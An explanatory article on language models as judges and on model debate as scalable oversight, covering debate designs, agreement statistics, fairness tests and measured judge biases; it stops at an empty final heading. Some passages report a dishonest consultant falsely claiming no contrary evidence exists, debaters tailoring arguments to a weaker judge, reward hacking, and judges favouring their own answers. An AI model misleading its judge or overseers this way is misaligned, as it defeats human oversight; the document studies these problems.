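# Can evaluation by language models be objective? Incentives, information and fairness in model debates

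## What is a model debate, and what can its designer set?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers increasingly use another language model to evaluate those replies. A *model judge* is a language model that scores an output, or picks a winner between two outputs or two debaters. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. In a *model debate*, two models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and then a judge, either a model or a person, decides.

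The main argument for model judges is their low cost. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out. These problems are worst when a developer needs grades continuously, during training or for a large public leaderboard. Older automatic metrics cost little to run, but they compare an output with a fixed rule or with a reference text that somebody must first write. They do poorly on open-ended tasks, where many different replies would be good. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) lists dialogue, summarisation and complex reasoning among the tasks that model judges now grade. Their verdicts are used in leaderboards, to filter training data, and as the reward signal when developers train new models. In that last use, a judge's mistakes can end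 up in the new model's behaviour.

Suppose a hospital group publishes a forty-page report on a trial of evening clinics at six hospitals, and we want to know which of two summaries is more accurate. According to summary A, waiting times fell at all six hospitals. According to summary B, they fell at four and rose at two. A table on page 31 supports B, but a sentence on page 2 ("waiting times fell across the group") seems to support A. The question of which summary is more accurate has a *ground truth*, an independently established correct answer against which anyone can check a verdict. Many of the questions that developers ask model judges have no ground truth.

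### A single judge

You et al. write the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge model, x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context that the designer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and what it learned in training to go on, so much of the design work consists of writing C. The context usually contains an instruction and a rubric (a list of criteria). Some designers add worked examples or a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

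The judge commonly either grades one output by itself (pointwise scoring) or picks the better of two (pairwise comparison). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt of each kind. In the pointwise prompt, the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. In the pairwise protocol, it can answer A, B or a tie. With the prompt in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the judge writes feedback against a rubric before giving a score from 0 to 4. As Vaugrante and Hagendorff note, there is no standard for such details, and researchers typically choose the prompt, the scale and the judge model by intuition.

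For the hospital report, a designer could give one judge the full text and both summaries, with a rubric that penalises every statement the report contradicts. The judge then has to find page 31 on its own. Some newer systems, which You and colleagues call agentic judges, can look for missing evidence before deciding, for instance by retrieving a document or running code.

### Two sides before a judge

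A single judge is in trouble when it cannot check the work it is grading. The research field that deals with this problem is *scalable oversight*: the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not do, or could not verify, alone. Debate entered the field with a proposal from OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their judge was a human and their debaters were AI systems, possibly far more capable than the human. The game has five parts:

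1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is *zero-sum*: whatever one agent gains the other loses, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it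 instead of covering everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. The two opponents choose that path, and each has a reason to steer towards the other's weakest claim. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The comparison fits the judge better than the debaters, who choose their own answers in the original game and may both defend the truth. Irving and colleagues were betting that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so training would lead agents to prefer honest answers. The debate was mainly a training method. Once training is over, a user can take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

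Later experiments often fix the sides in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models opposite answers to defend about a short story, and a judge who had not read the story chose between the answers. In the hospital case, one model would have to defend summary A and the other summary B, regardless of which summary each would have picked.

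The models in a debate can also have different roles. In the proposer–critic form, one model offers an answer and another assesses or attacks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reduces the procedure to three steps (answer, critique, judge) and applies it to code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. With the hospital report, the proposer might write a summary and the critic would search it for errors, without needing to write a rival summary.

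To learn whether the opponent adds anything, researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, which Khan and colleagues credit to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback, in which one system makes its case to an evaluator and nobody argues the other side. Experimenters assign the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right in half the cases. According to the strategy notes in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, when the judge asks for evidence on the other side, a dishonest consultant can reply that the text contains none. A consultant for summary A could say this despite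 the table on page 31, because there would be no opponent to quote the table.

### Panels, and the other kind of debate

A third arrangement replaces the single judge with several. A prompt gives each judge a *persona*, which is a character, viewpoint or role for the model to adopt. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, has a rigorous juror, a lenient one and a contrarian who looks for subtle failures. All of them score the same transcript, and the system treats their disagreement as information. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated user interfaces, draws its panel from a pool of 1,000 personas. The judges rate a screenshot independently, exchange opinions and then revise their ratings, which are combined using a weighted formula.

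For the hospital report, a panel might consist of a doctor, a statistician and a patient, all played by the same model. Each would read both summaries, say which is more accurate, read the others' reasons and vote. None of them has a summary to defend, which is the main difference from a two-sided debate.

The term "multi-agent debate" often refers to something other than a contest before a judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model each answer a question, criticise one another's answers, and revise their own until they agree. The copies are meant to produce a better answer, and they have no judge to persuade and gain nothing by winning. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies under this label and found no accepted definition; some of the systems they cover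 use a judge, while others just take a vote. Evidence that discussion improves a group's answers therefore does not show that a judge can trust the winner of a contest, or vice versa.

### Rewards and instructions

A designer first sets the *incentive*, which can mean a reward in training or an instruction in a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. These changes remain after training. An instruction such as "your goal is to convince the judge that summary A is better" doesn't change the weights. The model may well follow the instruction, but nothing happens to the model if the judge picks B.

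The two can point in opposite directions within one experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both sides of a proposer–critic debate about mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.) The proposer, Alice, writes a solution, and the critic, Bob, comments on it. A weaker judge model, which is not trained during the experiment, then votes eight times on whether Alice should win. Alice's reward from the judge is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice wins six of the eight votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change the players' best strategies.

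Kenton and colleagues wrote two alternative prompts for Bob. The "Honest Broker" prompt gives Bob a primary duty to the truth and requires Bob to confirm a correct solution. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt tells Bob to give the strongest possible evidence against Alice and never to suggest that the solution is correct. Bob's reward is 1 − r under both prompts, so an Honest Broker who confirms a correct solution follows the prompt but helps Alice win votes that reduce Bob's own reward. It would therefore be a mistake to call this critic "incentivised to be honest" because of its prompt.

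An intermediate option is to select for persuasiveness without training the debaters. For their strongest debaters, Khan and colleagues sampled sixteen candidates for an argument and had a preference model choose the most persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instead changed the debaters' weights through practice against copies of themselves, and each debater had an even chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

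### The remaining choices

Motger and colleagues count about a dozen interacting design decisions in any multi-agent debate, and warn that comparisons between studies become unreliable when papers don't report all of them. Most of the decisions that matter in a debate before a judge concern personas, information, timing or authority.

**Persona.** Motger and colleagues divide a persona into background, personality and stance. The model that defends summary A might have the background of a health economist and a stubborn personality; its stance is that A is the more accurate summary. A designer can set each part separately, for example by fixing a stance and leaving the background and personality blank, or by giving both debaters the same background and personality so that only their stances differ.

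**What each participant can see.** The *context allocation* determines which documents, earlier turns and facts about the judge each participant can see. When one participant can see relevant material that another cannot, there is an *information asymmetry*, and experimenters often create one on purpose. Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters more information than the judge as a substitute for using debaters who are cleverer than the judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had the whole story, while the judge had only the question, the possible answers and the transcript. A quotation tool marked each passage as verified if it matched the text, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Such a tool confirms that a quotation is in the document but not that it is representative, so the debater for summary A could get a verified mark for an unrepresentative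 quotation from page 2.

A designer can also let debaters reason in private. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a scratchpad that no other participant could read, and Kenton and colleagues likewise hid the players' reasoning from the judge and the opponent. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice in her prompt that the judge may be less capable than she is and will depend on her explanation. A debater that knows this can adapt its argument to the judge, for better or worse.

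**When and how long each side speaks.** In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker sees what the first has just written. In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write without seeing the other's current turn and can respond to it only in the next round. Khan and colleagues used three simultaneous rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so the judge could read up to 900 words from the models in either case. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for the critic, enforced partly by a penalty on the reward, and in some runs gave Alice a rebuttal. If the defender of summary B speaks last, it can cite the table on page 31 when the defender of A no longer has a chance to explain it away.

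**The judge and the judge's task.** The designer can use one judge or several, human or AI, and can let the judge ask questions. In the interactive version that Khan and colleagues describe, the judge can ask for clarification after each round. With several judges, the designer also needs a rule for combining their decisions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) varies the number of judges, their diversity and the combining rule. The wording of the judge's task matters just as much. Irving and colleagues suggested that the winner be the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Kenton and colleagues had their judge consider only whether Alice's final answer was correct, even if her reasoning was poor. In the hospital debate, a judge asked to pick the better-argued case could reasonably choose the model defending A if it argued well and its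 opponent never found page 31. A judge asked which summary is more accurate would have to consider whether both debaters had missed something.

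## What would make a model-run evaluation objective, and a debate fair?

Suppose the judge in the hospital debate picks summary B, the accurate one. Someone who calls that verdict "objective" could mean any of four things:

1. *Accuracy*: the judge's verdicts match the ground truth.
2. *Invariance*: the verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as which summary comes first.
3. *Agreement*: other judges reach the same verdicts from the same material.
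4. *Even-handedness*: on a contested question, the judge favours neither side.

Social scientists already have terms for part of this, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to model judges. A measure is *reliable* if it has few random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent. Systematic errors, which push measurements in one direction, reduce its *validity*. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable but not valid. Tests of invariance and agreement can expose an erratic judge, but they can easily miss one that is consistently wrong.

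### How the four come apart

A judge that approves everything has perfect invariance but is useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for milder forms of this problem by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others overstated the evidence, for example by turning a finding about one basin into a finding about all basins. Three human annotators decided which edits changed the claim. Chen and colleagues then set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of them. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed a verdict only 21% of the time. All seven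 were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

Judges can also agree because they share an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. Shared errors distort grading because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges in the study therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

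*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that even judges of different designs share errors. It compared ordinary model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Where a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. On all seven datasets with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This may be partly because the human raters, who gave higher marks than most of the judges, followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. In the hospital case, a doctor, a statistician and a patient played by one model could all stop at the sentence on page 2 and vote for summary A.

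Accuracy doesn't guarantee invariance either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 was the most accurate judge on one dataset, at 85.7%, but on another it changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the experimenters reversed the order of the two answers.

A judge that tosses a coin is even-handed, but it will be right only half the time on a question with two possible answers. Another judge could get every fact in the hospital report right and still side with whoever wants more evening clinics when the debate is about whether the clinics are worth the money. Nobody can answer that question from the report's tables, so an accuracy score can't reveal the preference.

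A high accuracy score can mislead if the labels are easy to guess. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in four public sets of paired answers, where random guessing would match 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch used a set of long answers to questions from Reddit to test a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. The rule matched 68.1% of the labels, and none of their judges did significantly better.

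### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two judges, or a judge and a set of labels, give the same verdict. It can be high even when a judge ignores what it is judging. If 90 of 100 summaries are accurate and 10 contain an error, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the labels 90% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, the three ordinary model judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study matched the human rating 39% to 55% of the time, while predicting the same rating for every reply matched it 60% of the time.

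*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of "accurate" and "error". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose judge X flags nine of the 100 summaries. Four of them contain an error and five don't. X therefore misses six errors and correctly approves 85 summaries.

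1. Raw agreement is (4 + 85) / 100 = 0.89.
2. X approves 91% of the summaries and the labels approve 90%, so by chance both would approve 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.819 of them.
3. X flags 9% and the labels flag 10%, so by chance both would flag 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009 of them.
4. Chance agreement is 0.819 + 0.009 = 0.828, and κ = (0.89 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.36.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts. Write TP for errors correctly flagged, TN for summaries correctly approved, FP for false alarms and FN for missed errors. Then

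MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For X this is (4 × 85 − 5 × 6) / √(9 × 10 × 90 × 91), which is also about 0.36. The two measures nearly coincide because X and the labels flag almost the same number of summaries. They differ more for a judge Y that flags 30 summaries, including all ten with errors:

| Judge (invented) | Raw agreement | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
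| Approves everything | 0.90 | 0 | undefined |
| X, flags 9 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Y, flags 30 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Raw agreement ranks the three judges in the opposite order to kappa. Whether Y is preferable to X depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, which these numbers don't measure. In a real example from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), the best set-up had 71.0% raw agreement with human preferences and a kappa of 0.549. Its judge could answer A, B or tie, and the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 36%.

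Agreement statistics also can't distinguish noise from a consistent slant. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with simulated marks from human and model graders. Agreement across the graders was worse than chance. Subtracting each grader's average leniency raised it substantially, so most of the disagreement came from humans giving systematically higher marks.

A reliability statistic that needs no correct labels may not measure a judge's errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. KR-20, a standard statistic of this kind, was 0.522 on the judge's marks and 0.523 on the correct marks, so it could hardly be measuring the judge's errors. In simulations, Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and moved KR-20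 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality. Separate error rates for missing and present items were much more informative, because they showed that the judge was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

These comparisons with labels assume that each case has one correct verdict, but human raters often don't agree on one. For a set of learner essays, Rao and Callison-Burch had to average several people's ratings. The average fell exactly halfway between two levels in 46.8% of cases, and they rounded it up. Such disagreement limits what a judge's score can show. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues put human agreement at a kappa of 0.920 and their best judge at 0.753, which leaves clear room for improvement. On another, the humans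 reached only 0.562 and the best judge 0.620, but those labels are too noisy to safely conclude that the judge is better than people at the task.

Raters can disagree without any of them having made a mistake. Suppose a rubric for the hospital report fails any summary that omits "an important finding", and a summary gives the correct average waiting time but doesn't mention the two hospitals where waits rose. A careful rater could defend a pass or a fail. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases like this, where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a single rater may consider more than one rating correct.

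Most studies nevertheless use *forced choice*, in which the rater must pick one rating. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater marks every rating that could reasonably apply. Forced choice doesn't record which other ratings the rater would have accepted. If 60% of raters pass the summary, it may be that 60% think only a pass is defensible, or that everyone thinks both ratings are defensible and 60% happened to choose a pass. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings seem right.

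This matters when a developer chooses a judge. A model and a person may have the same view of a borderline comment and still give it different ratings when they must pick one, which makes the model look worse than it is. Across eleven rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In a toxicity task with eight judges, described in an earlier version of the paper, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions to allow or suppress a comment were 30% less consistent with human ones.

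These figures depend on an assumption about how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The datasets contained only forced choices from humans, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for this share. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small overtook Claude only once the share reached about 30%. Some of the models were above that level, but nobody had measured the share for the human raters.

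They prefer to remove the indeterminacy where possible, for instance by adding a "maybe" option with instructions for when to use it, and otherwise recommend collecting response sets. For developers who already have forced-choice labels, a sample of 100 items rated with both forced choices and response sets recovered most of the benefit of using response sets throughout.

### Three meanings of a fair debate

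*Equal treatment* means that a debate's rules give both sides the same word limits, access to the same evidence and the same chance to reply. A designer can check this before any debate takes place.

*Equal responsiveness* requires the judge to move as far for a good argument from one side as for an equally good argument from the other. This movement is better measured by the proportional change in the odds, or the change in their logarithm, than by the change in percentage points. Suppose a judge's *prior belief*, the answer it would give before hearing any argument, is 80% in favour of summary A, or odds of 4 to 1. An argument strong enough to triple the odds for its own side would take the judge up to 92% if it supported A, a move of 12 percentage points, and down to 57% if it supported B, a move of 23 points. A judge that moved 12 points in either case would be giving B's argument too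 little weight.

In practice, it is hard to find two equally good arguments without relying on the judge's opinion of them. One solution is to write two versions of the hospital report that differ only in the table on page 31, which supports B in one version and A in the other. The debaters can then make nearly the same argument for opposite sides.

*Equal win rates* are the easiest of the three to measure and the weakest evidence. In the original hospital debate, the defender of summary B has the better case and should win almost every time, so if the defender of A won half the debates, we should worry about the judge. Equal win rates can also hide a bias if one side has the stronger case and the judge favors the other side just enough to cancel that advantage.

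Unequal win rates are better evidence of unfairness when they follow something the designer assigned at random. If a coin flip decides who speaks last, then over many debates the last speaker will have the better case about half the time, so a persistent advantage for last speakers must come from the order. No designer can randomise which position on a question has the better arguments, so a persistent advantage for one position may come from its arguments rather than from an unfair debate.

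### A swap test, with invented numbers

A *swap test* repeats a comparison with the order, sides or evidence exchanged, to check whether the verdict depends on the content. With a single judge and two written answers, it takes only two calls to the judge. Soumik shows the judge both orders, keeps the verdict if the judge picks the same answer each time, and otherwise records a tie.

A debate has more to exchange. Suppose the question is whether the hospital group should extend evening clinics to all its hospitals. One debater argues for extending them ("Extend") and the other against ("Hold"). One debater receives the full report and the other a two-page summary of it. We run 100 debates in each of the four combinations and count how many Extend wins:

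| Invented results: wins for Extend out of 100 | Extend has the full report | Extend has the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Extend speaks last | 82 | 48 |
| Extend speaks first | 70 | 32 |

The *order effect* compares the rows. Extend wins (82 + 48) / 2 = 65% of debates when it speaks last and (70 + 32) / 2 = 51% when it speaks first, a difference of 14 points. The *evidence effect* compares the columns. Extend wins 76% of debates when it has the full report and 40% when it has the summary, a difference of 36 points. Across all four cells, Extend wins 58%, which is 8 points above an even split. Neither advantage explains those 8 points, because each side spoke last equally often and had the full report equally often.

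Only the order effect is clearly a fault. A judge should respond to evidence, and one that ignored the contents of the full report would be like the insensitive judges that Chen and colleagues found. The 36-point difference would be alarming if the two documents contained the same facts in different words. The 8-point advantage for Extend is ambiguous. Extend may have the better case, the judge may have favoured it from the start, or the debater model may be better at arguing for it. One way to investigate is to repeat the experiment with a fictional report whose findings point the other way. If Extend keeps its advantage, the merits of its case probably don't explain it.

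The same analysis can be written as a *logistic regression*, which models the logarithm of the odds. Dubois and colleagues recommend models of this family for auditing judges, with each two-way factor coded as +1 or −1. If p is the probability that Extend wins, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁O + b₂E

where O is +1 if Extend speaks last and −1 if it speaks first, and E is +1 if Extend has the full report and −1 if it has the summary. For the table above, b₀ ≈ 0.38, b₁ ≈ 0.34 and b₂ ≈ 0.80. Going from first to last changes O by 2, so it multiplies Extend's odds by e^(2 × 0.34), or about 2. Having the full report instead of the summary multiplies them by about 5. With both factors balanced, the odds for Extend are e^0.38, or roughly 1.5 to 1.

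Speaking last adds 12 percentage points when Extend has the full report and 16 when it has the summary, but in log-odds, which the regression uses, both gains are about 0.67. The larger percentage gain therefore doesn't show that order matters more when a debater is short of evidence. Adding a term b₃OE to the equation would test for such an interaction, and in this example b₃ is almost exactly zero.

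If the 400 debates were independent, each coefficient would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.22, small enough to distinguish the order effect from chance. A real study would use many questions, and debates about the same question tend to go the same way, so they aren't independent. Soumik allows for this with a *mixed-effects* regression, which gives each test item its own baseline.

The design also can't show whether the judge responds equally to both sides, because whenever one debater gains the full report, the other loses it. Testing this would require a baseline condition in which both debaters have only the summary. We could then compare how much the log-odds change from that baseline when only Extend has the full report and when only Hold does.

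An average effect can also understate how many verdicts depend on speaking order. In 100 matched pairs of debates, a 14-point order effect could mean that 14 verdicts moved towards the last speaker and none towards the first. It could also mean that 20 moved towards the last speaker and six towards the first, so that 26 verdicts depended on the order. Reporting the share of changed verdicts alongside the average effect distinguishes these cases.

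A flaw in the evaluation software can look like bias in the judge. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges discuss their verdicts for up to three rounds, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the last. But whenever their program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not count how often this happened. They therefore decline to attribute the improvement to the discussion.

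## How biased are model judges, and do corrections or panels help?

Early research on biased model judges focused on *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Soumik measured it alongside other biases and found that formatting had a much larger effect. The experiments ran from April to June 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but the method works for any judge.

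### Isolating a bias

The method uses pairs of answers for which an unbiased judge should declare a tie. Soumik tests for position bias by showing the judge the same answer twice. The style test pairs an answer in Markdown (simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text) with the same content in plain prose, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. The length test pairs an answer of about 64 words with a version of about 178 words that adds padding but no new facts.

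The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it picks the other. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no preference. A judge that never declared a tie and picked the answer with Markdown 88% of the time would score 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
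| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Length bias differed in direction, so a correction that penalises long answers would reduce Llama's bias but increase Claude's, since Claude already slightly disfavoured padding. Longer answers are sometimes better, so Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges, including Claude, picked the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

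A preference for Markdown might also be reasonable, if formatted answers are easier to read. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the style pairs and picked Markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o picked it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges in 73% to 97%. Two readers are very few, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap of 40 percentage points between them and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude always picked Markdown for mathematics, where layout may help, and had no preference in creative writing. If summary A of the hospital report used bullet points and summary B was a plain paragraph, most of these judges would probably give A an undeserved advantage.

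The position scores could be low even if order affected verdicts, because a judge can easily see that two identical answers deserve a tie, and opposite preferences in different pairs cancel out in the average. Soumik's results on MT-Bench, a set of questions with human preferences between pairs of answers, suggest that order did matter. GPT-4o declared 14 ties in 400 comparisons when it saw each pair once, and 83 with Soumik's swap test, which turns conflicting verdicts into ties. Roughly 70 verdicts therefore changed with the order, even though GPT-4o had almost no bias towards either position on average.

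### What the corrections do

Soumik compared an uncorrected prompt with eight corrections. A chain-of-thought prompt requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and a rubric prompt requires scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Another correction gives the judge a reference answer. Others take a majority vote over several verdicts, either from the same model or from different ones. The swap test is also one of the eight, and the "Combined Budget" correction applies it to a single prompt that requires both the rubric scores and the step-by-step analysis.

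The table shows agreement with the labels on MT-Bench and on 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

| Judge | MT-Bench, uncorrected | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, uncorrected | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
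| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The best MT-Bench result, from Flash with the combined correction, cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude with the same correction cost about 15 times as much and did slightly worse. But the combined correction lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 13 points, largely because of how it handles ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each tie is a mistake. On MT-Bench, humans labeled 24% of cases as ties, while every uncorrected judge except Claude declared a tie only 3% or 4% of the time. A correction that produces more ties therefore has an advantage on MT-Bench, whether or not it reduces the judge's bias.

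Agreement sometimes rose while bias got worse. With the combined correction, Claude's style bias increased from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for short answers became a preference for long ones (+0.14). GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.28. Chain of thought reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but both remained large. No correction reduced length bias in every model. Soumik recommends giving all the answers the same formatting before the judge sees them, which removes the cue instead of relying on the judge to ignore it.

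### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A judge may pick its own answer over another model's because it is biased or because its answer is better. A strong model should often pick its own answers for the second reason. The judge may also repeat a mistake from its own answer when grading, as in the study of correlated errors by Kim and colleagues. That would raise its score even if it had no tendency to favour itself.

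Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate bias from quality by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

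β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. One of the two is designated as the target, and ρ₀ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and had a baseline of 43.4%, so β = 0.307, the highest of the twenty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, so it favoured other models' answers over its own. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three did neither.

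The study also tested whether more capable judges show less self-preference. Each model judged 100 pairs with a large difference in quality, and 13 of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these 13, six had a β above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and three were close to zero. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 both picked the better answer 82% of the time, but β rose from 0.024 to 0.226. Capability evidently doesn't guarantee impartiality, but the 13 models all scored between 81% and 87%, which is too narrow a range to predict the behavior of much stronger judges.

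β also doesn't fully separate bias from quality. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them will pick its own answers more often than the baseline predicts, because the baseline contains only other models' answers. β therefore includes any preference for a style that the judge itself uses. The two scoring models' quality scores had a correlation of only 0.658, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest style bias in Soumik's study. As a check, three human experts grouped answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. The figures for separate kinds of task are unusable because the paper gives β for one Qwen model on text generation as both 0.86 and 0.336.

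To reduce self-preference, Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority result. β fell by an average of 31.5% in four models with high self-preference, but LongCat's fell by 69.9% and the others' fell much less. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse, although it reduced style bias in Soumik's experiment.

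### What happens when the judge changes

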